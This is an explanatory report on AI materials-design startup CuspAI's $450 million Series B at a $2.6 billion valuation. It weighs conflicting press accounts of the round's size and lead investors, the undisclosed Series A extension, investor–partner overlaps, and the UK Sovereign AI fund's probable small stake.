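# CuspAI's $450 million funding round at a $2.6 billion valuation

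## What is CuspAI, and what had it raised before 2026?

CuspAI is a company in Cambridge, England, that uses artificial intelligence to design new materials. On 20 July 2026 it announced a $450m Series B, its third announced funding round, at a $2.6bn valuation. Two American venture capital firms, Kleiner Perkins and New Enterprise Associates (NEA), led the round, according to *CuspAI lands $450m round to accelerate AI materials discovery* (Coulter, 2026). Other investors included Jeff Bezos's family office, Bezos Expeditions. Latham & Watkins, the leads' law firm, published the same figures four days later in *Latham Advises Kleiner Perkins and NEA on CuspAI’s US$450 Million Series B* (2026). Sovereign AI (2026), a UK government body whose venture fund buys stakes in British AI companies, has confirmed that it also invested.

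### The founders

CuspAI was incorporated on 9 March 2024, according to its entry in the UK company register, Companies House's *Company Overview for CUSP AI LIMITED (15549537)*. Its two founders, Chad Edwards and Max Welling, have quite different backgrounds.

Edwards, the chief executive, is a chemist from South Wales. In a GBx interview, *CuspAI’s Dr Chad Edwards on Building Two Unicorns Before Turning 35*, Edwards described trying to make materials in a laboratory during a PhD, then moving into quantum computing because it might one day help to find new ones. Edwards worked in Google's quantum group and at the chemicals company BASF before joining Cambridge Quantum, which made software for quantum computers. Cambridge Quantum grew from 14 employees to more than 550 and merged with Honeywell's quantum business in 2021 to form Quantinuum.

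CuspAI's investors disagree about Edwards's exact position there. *From Algorithms to Atoms* (Tretikov, Chopin and Schoen, 2025), written for NEA, uses the title "Commercial Co-Founder", while *Material Revolution* (2026), a profile by Northzone, another backer, describes Edwards as the first commercial hire. The second account fits better with a company that already had 14 people. Either way, Edwards's job was to find large companies that would pay for an immature technology and work out what they might use it for, and CuspAI has needed much the same skill.

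Welling, the chief technology officer, is a machine-learning researcher who trained as a physicist. According to Coyne (2026) in *CuspAI*, Kleiner Perkins's account of its investment, Welling did his PhD under the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft and a postdoc under Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who now advises the company. He is also a professor at the University of Amsterdam and held senior research posts at the chipmaker Qualcomm and then Microsoft.

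Welling is best known for inventing the variational autoencoder with Durk Kingma. It is a neural network that learns to compress each example in a dataset into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the example from that list. Training tends to give similar examples similar numbers. After successful training, a user can choose a new list within the same range and run the part of the network that rebuilds examples to get one that wasn't in the dataset. A network trained on pictures of faces produces new faces, and one trained on molecules or crystals produces new structures, though the method doesn't guarantee that a chemist could make them.

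Edwards dates the idea for the company to late 2023, when technical papers began to suggest that researchers could use machine learning to find new materials without waiting for quantum computers. Welling had just left Microsoft and had independently reached the same view. He told Kahn (2025), in *Startup aiming to build AI models for chemistry adds two AI ‘godfathers’*, that large companies suffered from bureaucracy and "viscosity", and that a startup could focus entirely on materials.

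### Inverse design

Chemists have mostly found new materials by choosing a promising substance, making it, measuring it, and using the result to choose the next one. Tretikov and colleagues say that taking a material from idea to deployment usually costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars and takes a decade or more. In inverse design, the designer instead starts with the desired properties and works back to a material that might have them.

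When CuspAI announced its plans in June 2024, SiliconANGLE reported an example from Welling in which a customer asks for a material that selectively binds carbon dioxide under specified conditions. If the customer wanted to capture the gas from ordinary air, the input would be a set of requirements for the material. It has to bind carbon dioxide, which makes up only about 0.04% of air, without also binding nitrogen, oxygen or water vapour, and water vapour is the harder problem. It also has to release the carbon dioxide when gently warmed, because heat is a large part of the running cost, and survive many such cycles.

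A generative model, loosely descended from the variational autoencoder, then proposes structures. For this job they might be metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals in which carbon-based struts connect metal atoms. Changing the metal or the strut changes the size of the pores and how strongly they attract a given gas, and there are far more combinations than anyone could make. Other models and physical simulations estimate how each proposed structure would behave. The system discards the poor ones, adjusts the better ones and runs the estimates again. People in a laboratory then make and test a short list of candidates, which until then exist only as predictions.

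CuspAI began with carbon capture. In *CuspAI bags US$30 million, taps AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to tackle climate*, Tsai and Chen described its first project as software to improve the porous structures used in carbon capture plants. Edwards told Maddyness (2025) that capturing carbon dioxide directly from air would become much more realistic at scale if the cost fell below $150 a tonne.

A common criticism of this kind of work is that the materials a computer suggests are impossible or prohibitively expensive to make. Kahn notes that chemists had criticized two much larger efforts on these grounds: Google DeepMind's GNoME, which produced formulas for 380,000 stable new materials in 2023, and a Microsoft project that generated 32 million candidate compounds for batteries. In March 2025, CuspAI was still developing its intended remedy, a model that judges how easily a chemical company could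 make a given substance. It was also running a collection of models, each good at one aspect of the problem, and building an agent to coordinate them, a role its MIRA software now fills.

That month, Edwards told Maddyness that the platform worked ten times faster than existing methods, with "a projected 90% success rate", against about 6% for the status quo. An unnamed speciality chemicals company was only then prototyping CuspAI's first designs, so CuspAI can't have had much of a record on which to base that projection.

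CuspAI did not plan to manufacture anything itself. Under the business model Welling described to Kahn, commercial partners make and test the compounds, and CuspAI keeps part of the intellectual property and collects licence fees and royalties once a compound sells. This keeps costs down because the company needs no chemical plants, but it delays most of the income until a partner has tested a compound, scaled up production and found buyers.

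### How a venture round works

A company with little revenue and years of research ahead usually can't borrow much, so it sells shares. In a venture round, it issues new shares and a group of investors buys them on the same main terms. Rounds are conventionally named in order, starting with the seed round, then Series A, Series B and so on, and none has a fixed size.

One investor, or sometimes two, leads a funding round by negotiating the price and terms with the founders. The others then decide whether to join at that price, so a famous participant can attract most of the attention without having helped set the valuation. Leads often invest the most money and take a board seat, but neither is required.

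Once the lead investor and the company agree, they sign a term sheet, a mostly non-binding outline of the main terms that is a few pages long. Lawyers then draft the full contracts while the investors check the company's accounts, ownership and technology, and other investors ask for a share of the round. At the closing, everyone signs the binding contracts and the investors send the money. Weeks or months can pass between the term sheet and the closing. In that time the list of investors usually changes, and the amount may too. Press reports that a company is "in talks" generally date from this period or earlier.

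The investors are of several kinds. A venture capital firm such as NEA invests money raised from institutions such as pension funds and universities, and has to return it with a profit within roughly a decade. Large companies such as Nvidia and Samsung have venture arms, which may value access to a technology as much as the return. A family office manages the wealth of one person or family. It has no outside backers to repay, so it can wait longer or take more unusual risks if the owner wishes.

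The valuation is the price per share multiplied by the number of shares, and there are two ways of stating it. The pre-money valuation is what the parties agree the company is worth before the new investment. The post-money valuation adds the new cash:

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new investment

new investors' stake = new investment ÷ post-money valuation

Reports don't always make clear whether a valuation is pre-money, which excludes the new investment, or post-money, which includes it. Bloomberg's *Cursor In Talks to Raise $2 Billion at Over $50 Billion Value* (2026), on an AI coding company, specifies that the valuation is "not including the investment". If the figures were exactly $2 billion and $50 billion, Cursor would be worth $52 billion after the round, and the new investors would own just under 4% of it. They would own exactly 4% if $50 billion were the post-money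 valuation, so the distinction hardly matters here. It matters more when the round is large relative to the company's valuation.

### The seed round, June 2024

CuspAI announced its first funding, a $30m seed round, three months after incorporation. Hoxton Ventures of London led it, with large contributions from Basis Set Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners. Seven smaller funds also joined, as did individual investors including Mehdi Ghissassi and Dorothy Chou of Google DeepMind. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on US$30 Million Seed Fundraising of CuspAI* (2024) describes the purpose broadly, as developing and deploying machine-learning algorithms for designing molecules and materials.

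Hoxton typically invests between $500,000 and $5m, according to Silicon Canals. Either it invested much more than usual in CuspAI, or other investors supplied most of the $30m.

The same announcement included Hinton's appointment as an adviser and a partnership with Meta. CuspAI joined OpenDAC, a project run by Meta's AI researchers and the Georgia Institute of Technology on materials that absorb carbon dioxide from the air. By March 2025, CuspAI had about 25 staff, including recruits from Google DeepMind and its drug-discovery sister company, Isomorphic Labs. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Kristin Persson, who leads a large public database of material properties at Berkeley, had also become advisers by then.

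Northzone, which had invested in the seed round, repeats a rumour that someone offered a billion dollars for the company within months of its founding. Edwards would not discuss it. Investors valued the company at about half that more than a year later, which is hard to reconcile with the rumour, although buyers of AI startups sometimes pay mainly for the people.

### The Series A, September 2025

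Before the second round closed, Bloomberg's *CuspAI in Talks to Raise $100 Million to Find New Materials* (2025), published on 5 August, reported that NEA was ready to co-lead it. On 10 September, CuspAI announced a $100m round led jointly by NEA and Temasek, Singapore's state-owned investment company. Nvidia's venture arm, Samsung Ventures, Hyundai Motor Group and most of the seed investors also took part. Quested (2025), in *CuspAI confirms $100m+ raise from global heavyweights as Hyundai joins throng*, also lists several well-known individuals as investors, including Kingma, Welling's collaborator on the variational autoencoder. Lila Tretikov, who had led the investment for NEA, was to join CuspAI's board.

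Hyundai was a shareholder and had also agreed to work with CuspAI on sustainable energy. The Finnish chemicals company Kemira had partnered with CuspAI to look for materials that remove PFAS (long-lasting industrial pollutants, often called "forever chemicals") from water. Hyundai's investment is some evidence that a large manufacturer and potential customer took the technology seriously. It is weaker evidence that the shares were worth what Hyundai paid, since Hyundai could gain from the partnership even if the shares did badly.

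The $520m valuation comes from one unnamed source, whom Kahn (2025), in *AI for chemistry startup CuspAI raises $100 million in new venture capital*, described as familiar with the deal. CuspAI would not comment on it. The figure is probably about right, because Mishcon de Reya (2025), the law firm that acted for CuspAI, put the valuation at over $500m. Kahn does not specify whether the figure is pre-money or post-money. The data firm Sacra calls it post-money, in which case the company was worth $420m before the round and investors bought about 19% of it for their $100m. If it was pre-money, they bought about 16%.

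CuspAI then had about 30 employees, which put its valuation at roughly $17m per employee. That valuation was based much more on what they might build and on early partnerships than on sales. Edwards told Kahn that the money would go on hiring and on new offices, particularly in Asia. According to Mishcon de Reya's notice, it would also fund work on "synthesis-aware" models, which favour materials a factory could produce. By then the company was also developing materials for its own projects, though most of its effort still went into orders from partners.

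### The money it did not announce

The two announced rounds come to $130m, but Konrad (2026) reported in *Scoop* in April that a previously unreported extension of the Series A had taken CuspAI's total above $200m. An extension lets investors buy more shares as part of a round that has already closed, sometimes at the same price and sometimes at a higher one.

The company's own numbers support Konrad's account. A biography of Edwards that London Tech Week published for its June 2026 conference gives "over $200M" raised, about $70m more than the $130m announced before the Series B. After the Series B, CuspAI listed its total on its website as over $650m, which is also about $70m more than the $580m from the three announced rounds. A single extension could explain both gaps.

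It is less clear when the extra money arrived, so CuspAI had raised between $130m and a little over $200m by the end of 2025.

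## How did the round grow to $450m, and who led it?

CuspAI's Series B more than doubled in size between the first press report in April 2026 and the company's announcement in July. Kleiner Perkins and NEA led the round. One outlet's account of a Financial Times story named Jeff Bezos's family office as the lead, but two other accounts of the same story don't include that claim.

### From $200m to $450m

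On 21 April, Sun reported for Bloomberg in *Temasek-backed CuspAI set to boost value above US$1 bil* that CuspAI was discussing a round of at least $200m, citing anonymous people familiar with the talks. One of them said that any round would value the company at well above $1bn, but nobody had signed a term sheet. The talks were at an early stage, with no agreed price and quite possibly no lead investor. The article doesn't mention Kleiner Perkins, and it mentions Bezos only as the founder of a competitor, Project Prometheus.

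Eight weeks later, on 17 June, the Financial Times reported a much larger round. According to The Next Web's *Jeff Bezos is backing a two-year-old Cambridge AI lab*, CuspAI was raising about $400m at a $2.6bn valuation. Investors had signed term sheets, which are much better evidence of a round than talks, but the deal had not closed. Deutscher (2026), in *AI material discovery startup CuspAI reportedly raising $400M round*, gives the same amount, valuation and status.

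On 20 July CuspAI confirmed that it had raised $450m, again at a $2.6bn valuation, as Reuters' *UK government, Bezos back CuspAI's $450 million round* reported. The company had declined to comment on the April and June stories, so this was the first figure for the round that didn't depend on anonymous sources.

The announcement doesn't give a closing date. CuspAI launched its AI Materials Foundry on the day of the announcement, and companies often delay announcing a finished round until they have other news. The round probably closed in the five weeks after the Financial Times story, though venture rounds sometimes close in stages. Sovereign AI didn't publish its own notice until August, but Reuters had named the UK fund as an investor on 20 July, so the late notice doesn't mean the fund invested late.

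The round may appear to have doubled between April and June partly because of how the early story was worded. "At least" $200m and "well above" $1bn were minimums, and the final figures are consistent with them. CuspAI may have hoped for much more from the start. Founders often set a modest target because exceeding it looks better than falling short. Bloomberg's report on the Series A, by contrast, appeared only five weeks before the announcement and had the amount right.

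If the target really did double, the higher valuation would help explain why CuspAI was willing to take the extra money. Raising $200m at exactly $1bn post-money would have meant selling 20% of the company, while raising $450m at $2.6bn post-money means selling about 17%. CuspAI could therefore raise more than twice as much without necessarily giving up a larger stake.

### The last $50m

The round grew by another $50m between June and July, while the headline valuation stayed at $2.6bn. None of the July accounts explains the increase.

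The most likely explanation is that more investors joined. The June reports named only Kleiner Perkins and Bezos Expeditions, while the list Latham & Watkins published on 24 July has 17 firms. Many of the other 15 had probably committed by June, but a few later investors could easily have added $50m between them. Or the round may have barely grown. The Next Web wrote "about" $400m, and someone describing an unfinished deal to a journalist may well have rounded the number.

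The extra $50m left the valuation at $2.6bn. Its effect on the share price depends on whether the parties had fixed that figure as the post-money or pre-money valuation. If it was post-money, the extra cash reduced the pre-money valuation from $2.2bn to $2.15bn, and investors paid about 2% less per share. If it was pre-money, the price per share stayed the same, and the company was worth $3.05bn after the round instead of $3bn.

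Rounding could also hide the $50m change, since any valuation between $2.55bn and $2.65bn rounds to $2.6bn. The constant headline figure is therefore poor evidence that the terms stayed exactly the same.

### Who led the round?

The two lead investors, Kleiner Perkins and NEA, and their lawyers agree on who led the round. Coyne wrote on the day of the announcement that Kleiner Perkins was co-leading it. Three days later, *From Algorithms to Atoms, Part II* (Tretikov, Chopin and colleagues, 2026) said that NEA was co-leading with Kleiner Perkins, and listed Bezos Expeditions as a participant. Latham & Watkins, which advised the lead investors, names the same two firms in its notice. The notice is probably the best single piece of evidence, because a law firm knows who its clients were.

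Tech.eu's *Jeff Bezos and Sovereign AI back CuspAI in $450M raise* and UKTN's *CuspAI raises £334m and launches AI Materials Foundry* (2026) credit Bezos Expeditions with "significant participation". Tech.eu puts the phrase in quotation marks, so it presumably comes from CuspAI. The phrase suggests a large investment but gives no amount. Bezos Expeditions could even have invested more than Kleiner Perkins or NEA without leading the round.

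The other version dates from June, when The Next Web wrote that Bezos Expeditions was leading the round "alongside Kleiner Perkins". Deutscher, writing about the same Financial Times story on the same day, put both firms "among the participants". BusinessCloud, also citing the Financial Times, wrote that the round "includes" them. If the Financial Times had named Bezos Expeditions as the lead, it would be strange for two of the three accounts to omit such a newsworthy detail.

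The Next Web also had a reason to emphasise Bezos. Much of its article is about his growing interest in AI for the physical world, and it appeared six days after the public launch of Prometheus. The Next Web most likely read a report that Bezos was backing the round and wrote that he was leading it, though the Financial Times may also have described him as leading it.

*CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push* (Dina, 2026), also in The Next Web, seems to imply that the lead changed between June and July. It names Kleiner Perkins and NEA as leads and says the raise was "then led by Bezos's family office" in June. But its source for the June lead is The Next Web's own June article, so it isn't independent evidence.

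The valuation was already $2.6bn in June, which is some evidence against a change of lead. If Bezos's office had been leading then, it would have had to agree the price and step back, and Kleiner Perkins and NEA would have had to take over at the same valuation. This can happen, but loose wording in a news story is much more common.

NEA's role in June is less clear. The Next Web's June article doesn't mention NEA, and Deutscher and BusinessCloud name only Kleiner Perkins and Bezos Expeditions as investors in the new round. NEA may have been a co-lead from the start and attracted less attention because it was already a shareholder. Or it may have become a co-lead after the Financial Times story, in which case some of the extra $50m could be NEA's.

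The leads matter mainly because they set the price that the other investors accepted. NEA already owned part of CuspAI, so a high price also raised the paper value of the shares it had bought in 2025. Kleiner Perkins was not among the named investors in the seed round or the Series A, so its agreement is better evidence that an outsider thought $2.6bn was reasonable. Bezos's participation suggests that his office was willing to pay that price, but there's no good evidence that it helped set it.

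### How much has CuspAI raised in total?

The three announced rounds come to $580m, of which $130m came before the Series B. The totals on CuspAI's website and in Tech.eu's article are both higher. Subtracting the announced rounds from each total shows how much money is unaccounted for:

| Source | Total raised | Before the Series B (total minus $450m) | Unexplained (minus a further $130m) |
|---|---|---|---|
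| CuspAI | over $650m | over $200m | over $70m |
| Tech.eu | more than $670m | more than $220m | more than $90m |

The two totals are compatible, because a company that had raised $670m could truthfully write "over $650m", and companies often use round numbers on their websites. If Tech.eu is right, about $90m is unexplained. But Tech.eu doesn't give a source for its total, so $70m is the safer minimum.

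Most of this money probably came from the Series A extension. Sky News' *Cambridge 'materials science' start-up CuspAI nears $1bn valuation* (2025) reported on new funding in late 2025, which a person close to the company described as an extension of that round. CuspAI declined to comment then too.

Sun's April article says the extension valued CuspAI at close to $800m. One of Sun's sources said it came after the company won commercial contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Those contracts would give investors a reason to pay more than they had in September, although contract value isn't the same as revenue received. Sun doesn't report how much the extension raised.

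A smaller part of the gap may come from the original Series A. Prosus (2025), one of the investors, called it a "$100M+" round, so the $130m for the first two rounds is a minimum. If the Series A raised $110m, for example, the extension would need to account for only $80m of a $90m gap.

The valuations show that investors paid more per share in the extension than in the Series A. If the extension raised $90m, and the $800m valuation and the $520m that Tech.eu gives for the Series A are both post-money, the company was worth $710m just before the extension. That is more than a third above its value after the Series A. At the old share price, $90m of new cash would have raised the valuation to only $610m.

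The extension also makes the Series B increase look smaller. Tech.eu calls the $2.6bn valuation a five-fold jump from September 2025, and Coulter also measures from the September round. Both comparisons omit the extension, which had already valued CuspAI at close to $800m. The Series B increased that valuation a little more than three-fold, which is still very fast for a few months.

Share filings should show the size of the extension. Within a month of issuing new shares, a British company must file a form with Companies House listing the number of shares and the amount paid for each. The amounts on the forms Cusp AI Limited filed between the Series A and the Series B would add up to the money raised in that period, apart from any loans or grants that CuspAI includes in its total.

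The company's annual accounts are a rougher check. The first set ends on 31 March 2025, before the Series A. If CuspAI has kept the same year-end, the next set is due by the end of December 2026, and its balance sheet should include both the Series A and the extension.

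## Who invested, and how much came from the UK government?

Seventeen firms and at least one individual invested in CuspAI's Series B. The UK government's fund, Sovereign AI, was one of them, but the amount it invested isn't public. It usually invests between £1m and £10m, so the government probably supplied at most about 3% of the $450m and owns at most about 0.5% of the company.

### The investors

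The table combines the list of firms from Latham & Watkins with one more name from Coulter, the venture capitalist John Doerr.

| Kind of investor | New to CuspAI | Returning |
|---|---|---|
| Venture and growth firms | Kleiner Perkins (co-lead), Glade Brook Capital Partners, Lux Capital, StepStone, Tru Arrow Partners | NEA (co-lead), Basis Set Ventures, Giant Ventures, Northzone, Phoenix Court, Touring Capital |
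| Family office | Bezos Expeditions | None |
| Corporate investors | AMD Ventures | Prosus |
| State-backed investors | Sovereign AI (UK), Invest-NL (Netherlands) | Temasek (Singapore) |
| Individuals | John Doerr | None |

The amount each investor contributed is not public. An equal split would have been $25m each, but lead investors normally contribute much more than the average and individuals much less.

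Doerr became chairman of Kleiner Perkins in 2016, so his investment is hardly independent of the firm's. Tech.eu gives his affiliation as Doerr Capital, which suggests that he also invested his own money.

Eight of the 17 firms already owned shares. Investors in earlier rounds usually have the right to buy enough of the new shares to keep their percentage of the company. A firm with 5% of CuspAI would have had to spend $22.5m to do so. This may be why Hoxton Ventures, which led the seed round and rarely invests more than $5m in a company, isn't on the list. Lightspeed Venture Partners also backed the seed round and isn't on the list, but cost is less likely to explain its absence because it is a much larger firm. Coulter still counts Lightspeed among CuspAI's existing investors, so it has presumably kept its shares.

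Nvidia, Samsung and Hyundai invested in CuspAI's Series A, but none of the lists of Series B investors includes them. They can be mistaken for Series B investors partly because CuspAI's standard description of itself names Nvidia's venture arm, Samsung and Hyundai alongside Kleiner Perkins and Bezos Expeditions. That description, which the Henry Royce Institute (2026), a British materials research body, reproduced on the day of the announcement, is correct for all the rounds together. Any of the three may have bought a few more shares in the Series B without publicity, and the Latham & Watkins list is slightly incomplete, since it omits Doerr.

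### Why the lead investors say they invested

Kleiner Perkins and NEA each published a short post explaining their investment. Both posts are partly marketing, and Coyne ends the Kleiner Perkins post by mentioning that CuspAI is hiring, but they show which arguments the two firms think are strongest.

Coyne mainly argues that CuspAI has an answer to the usual criticism of AI-designed materials, because its software also simulates whether a laboratory could make each candidate. In Coyne's view, this "turns a clever model into a real product". Coyne also cites the team's strengths, namely Welling's scientific record, Edwards's time at Quantinuum and the well-known advisers.

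NEA made its case for the team in 2025, and its new post focuses on what has changed since. Tretikov and colleagues write that NEA first invested because of CuspAI's people, data, model quality and early partnerships, and that the company has since made significant progress with customers. They also argue that CuspAI now uses the world's largest curated collections of experimental materials data, and that each project adds to its lead. They like the partner-based business model because it needs little capital. That reason fits a little awkwardly with a $450m round, although researchers and computing are expensive.

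Both firms rely on the same example, CuspAI's PFAS project for Kemira, in which the company searched about 300 trillion possible structures and ended with 20 candidates. Tretikov and colleagues call the candidates "validated" but say in the same sentence that they are for testing and validation. Coyne calls them designs that are now advancing into development, which is the safer description. Because both investors cite the same project, their posts provide less evidence than if each had cited a different one. NEA also names partnerships with ASML and Hyundai but gives no results for them.

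Neither post gives a revenue figure, a forecast or a comparison with similar companies to support the $2.6bn valuation. This is normal for such posts, and the two firms will have seen CuspAI's accounts and contracts before they agreed to the valuation. But outsiders can learn from the posts only why the firms like the company, not why they think it is worth $2.6bn.

Doerr gave Tech.eu a slightly different reason, saying that CuspAI already uses one platform to work on hard problems in several industries. If that is right, it matters a good deal for the company's value, because a firm that can reuse the same models for water filters and chip materials can grow faster than one that has to build new software for each customer. The latter grows about as fast as it can hire.

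### What Bezos may want

Bezos doesn't seem to have explained this investment publicly, so his motive mostly has to be inferred from his other investments and his general remarks about AI.

Bezos invested through his family office, not through Amazon or Prometheus, the AI company for engineering and manufacturing that he co-founded and helps run. PYMNTS's *Jeff Bezos’ Family Office Accelerates AI Bets*, which draws on a CNBC report, lists five AI investments by the office in June 2026: CuspAI; Prometheus; General Intuition, which trains models to act in physical space; the robotics company Generalist; and Flourish, which bases its models on the human brain. Four of the five involve physical things in some way. The office's earlier AI investments were more varied, and The Next Web lists the chatbot developer Anthropic, the search company Perplexity and the robot maker Figure AI among them.

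Bezos told CNBC that month that invention makes civilisations wealthy, and that Prometheus is building tools to speed it up. CuspAI fits that view well. Prometheus hopes to help design products such as jet engines, which run more efficiently at higher temperatures, but their materials limit how hot they can run.

This leaves open whether CuspAI will supply Prometheus or compete with it. Sun's April article for Bloomberg described Prometheus as a competitor. If so, owning part of both is a reasonable hedge for Bezos but could be a problem for CuspAI, since large shareholders often receive regular information about a company's finances and plans. Startups usually deal with this by limiting what such an investor can see. North American Clean Energy's *CuspAI Launches ‘AI Materials Foundry’ a Global Network to Accelerate Breakthrough Discoveries* reproduces a list of the foundry's founding partners,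 and Prometheus is not on it. The two companies may work together later, but there is no public sign of it yet.

The Flourish deal gives a rough idea of what "significant participation" might mean in dollars. According to PYMNTS, Bezos put close to $100m into Flourish's $500m round at a $2.5bn valuation, both very similar to CuspAI's figures. The same share of CuspAI's round would be about $90m, or 3.5% of the company. This is a guess from a single comparison, and the real figure could easily be half or double.

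### Investors that are also partners

Several companies have more than one connection to CuspAI. AMD, the American chip designer, has the most. Its venture arm invested in the Series B, AMD itself joined the Foundry as a founding partner, and one of its directors, Abhi Talwalkar, became an adviser to CuspAI on the day of the announcement. Talwalkar also chairs Lam Research, another founding partner, which makes machines for etching and coating chips.

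| Company | CuspAI shares | Founding partner of the Foundry | Other connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Series B | Yes | Talwalkar is a director |
| Nvidia | Series A | Yes | Supplies computing to the Foundry |
| Samsung | Series A | Yes | None announced |
| Hyundai | Series A | Yes | Works with CuspAI on clean energy |
| Lam Research | None announced | Yes | Talwalkar is chairman |
| Meta | None announced | Yes | Customer; supplies chemistry models |
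| Kemira | None announced | Yes | Customer |
| ASML | None announced | Not on the list | Customer; its former president advises CuspAI |

Talwalkar joined the advisory board, as Reuters reported, not the board of directors. The Star's *British AI startup targets new materials* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, refers only to "the board", which could mislead. Unlike directors, advisers don't vote on the company's decisions or have legal duties to it. Startups often pay advisers partly in shares.

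AMD has much more reason to invest in CuspAI now than when the startup was mainly working on carbon capture. Edwards told Bloomberg that CuspAI had turned towards chip materials over the past year because the chip industry's suppliers were "frantically searching" for them.

These overlaps weaken the partnerships as evidence of demand. If a manufacturer invests $20m in a startup and then pays it $5m for a research project, the startup can report $5m of revenue from a famous customer. But the customer may have ordered the project partly to help a company it partly owns, or to learn more about the technology before investing again. A startup may also buy from its investors. Nvidia's venture arm owns shares in CuspAI, which needs a lot of the kind of computing Nvidia sells. AMD sells competing chips and would presumably like some of that business.

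A corporate investor may also care little about the price, as with Hyundai in the Series A. For a company the size of AMD or Samsung, a stake worth a few tens of millions of dollars is a cheap way to get early access to materials that could matter to its main products.

The reply is that these companies know the problem better than anyone else. An engineer at a chipmaker can tell whether a proposed material would survive the manufacturing process and roughly what an improvement would be worth, while most venture capitalists would have to ask an expert. If such companies invest after looking closely, that should count for more than a generalist fund's approval. imec's *CuspAI launches ‘AI Materials Foundry’ a global network to accelerate breakthrough discoveries* quotes Heung-Soo Kim, a Hyundai executive, as saying that Hyundai has been working closely with CuspAI on fundamental materials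 problems. Hyundai has chosen to continue after having about a year to judge the work from the inside.

The reply is convincing for Samsung but less so for AMD and Nvidia. Samsung makes memory chips in its own factories and buys the materials for them. AMD and Nvidia design chips and pay other companies to manufacture them, so they know what properties they want but have less direct experience of the chemistry. Geetika Gupta of Nvidia told Bloomberg that Nvidia would most likely work on new materials in "three-way collaborations" with CuspAI and another company, which probably reflects this. The Hyundai executive's statement doesn't mention a material that Hyundai intends to use.

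Orders from companies that don't own shares in CuspAI are better evidence. Kemira, ASML and Meta are not on any of the published investor lists, so they probably have no financial interest in CuspAI looking successful. Meta is a doubtful case because it both supplies models to CuspAI and receives its work, and it isn't clear how much either company pays the other. ASML's former president, Martin van den Brink, advises CuspAI. He may have helped with the introduction, but that wouldn't make a company of ASML's size pay for something useless. A second, larger order from Kemira or ASML would be more informative than an investment from another chip company.

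### Sovereign AI and the size of its stake

The UK government launched Sovereign AI in April 2026 with £500m to invest in British AI companies. EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026) describes it as an attempt to move as fast as a venture firm while offering things that only a state can. Sovereign AI's chair, James Wise, is a partner at the venture firm Balderton Capital. The Chancellor added £140m in the autumn Budget, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026), and the fund now puts its size at over £600m.

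The fund can buy shares on market terms, give a company up to a million hours on graphics processors in the UK's public supercomputers, and speed up visas for its recruits. Sovereign AI lists six priority sectors on its website, including scientific discovery, which covers materials design. Spokesperson Michael Gaffney told EMEA Finance that the fund judges companies on technical merit, commercial potential and relevance to UK priorities.

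CuspAI was Sovereign AI's fourth equity investment. The first was Callosum, a Cambridge University spinout that works on AI infrastructure. The second was Ineffable Intelligence, which is led by former DeepMind researcher David Silver and builds systems that learn from experience. The third was Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company founded by Demis Hassabis. Ten days after CuspAI's announcement, the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* described the chip company OLIX as the fifth.

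The fund does not comment on individual amounts, and its notice about CuspAI gives none. Tech.eu puts the fund's usual investment at £5m to £10m, while the fund's website and EMEA Finance both say £1m to £10m. The wider range is safer to use, although an investment near £1m would be odd for a company of this size.

UKTN converts the $450m to £334m, which is about $1.35 to the pound. At that rate, and if $2.6bn is the post-money valuation:

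| Cheque | In dollars | Share of the round | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1m | $1.35m | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| £5m | $6.75m | 1.5% | 0.26% |
| £10m | $13.5m | 3.0% | 0.52% |

The fund describes £10m as the most it will invest. If $2.6bn is the pre-money valuation, that would have bought 0.44% of the company. £10m is also about half of what each of the 18 named investors would have put in if they had split the round equally. The fund could have made an exception and invested more, but a much larger investment would probably have been announced.

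The Dutch state also invested, through its investment company, Invest-NL. Invest-NL (2026) doesn't give an amount either, but it is more specific about what it hopes to gain. It describes keeping knowledge and talent connected to the Netherlands as an important part of the investment, and CuspAI has a team at Lab42, a building in Amsterdam's science park. Joséphine Kant, then Sovereign AI's head of ventures, said more generally that companies like CuspAI should be able to grow "not despite being in the UK, but because of it".

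Two governments have bought shares in CuspAI, each hoping that more of the company will grow in its own country. These aims don't conflict while CuspAI is hiring everywhere, but they would if it had to choose where to put a large laboratory or where to make cuts. Neither government's notice mentions any binding commitment on jobs or location. Temasek, the third state-owned investor, differs because it mainly invests Singapore's wealth for a return and had already co-led the Series A.

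### Did the round need public money?

The government's case for investing rests on a common British complaint that the country produces some of the best scientific ideas, but other countries build the industries and keep the wealth. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made this argument in the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026), which announced a later investment in the chip company Fractile. EMEA Finance adds that fewer than half of Britain's top AI academics stay in the country and that many founders leave for the United States once their companies reach a certain size. CuspAI is the sort of company the government has in mind, since it has British headquarters but American lead investors and a new operation in California.

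Gaffney said that the fund also expects to make a return for the Exchequer overall, though it can't promise that every company will succeed. *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, by the law firm Travers Smith, traces this thinking to the economist Mariana Mazzucato. In this model, the state supports companies in the "Valley of Death", when they are too far from selling anything to attract enough private money. The state keeps its shares when private investors arrive later, and the few great successes pay for the failures.

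CuspAI doesn't fit that model very well. Private investors had put about $200m into it before the government bought any shares, and by then it was worth $2.6bn. The government took little of the early risk and will get less of the early growth. At the seed stage, £10m would have bought a large part of the company. For a £10m stake to pay back the fund's original £500m by itself now, CuspAI would have to become 50 times as valuable, or $130bn, and in practice even more, because later rounds would dilute the stake.

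The round is also unlikely to have depended on Sovereign AI's money. Sixteen other firms and Doerr were investing, and the total had grown by about $50m in the last few weeks, several times the fund's largest cheque. If the fund had stayed out, another investor would very probably have bought its shares.

In May 2026 the technology news site The Stack contrasted Sovereign AI's stated focus on startups with its investment in Isomorphic Labs, a Google-owned company that was raising $2.1bn. A £10m investment would have been about 0.6% of that round. When Sovereign AI launched, the startup news site 150sec called it "a vanity investment fund" and argued that a fund which spends taxpayers' money should be more open about how it chooses companies. According to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026), some venture capitalists expected the fund to be slow and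 bureaucratic. The CuspAI investment is some evidence against this, since the fund was only three months old and joined a competitive round on time.

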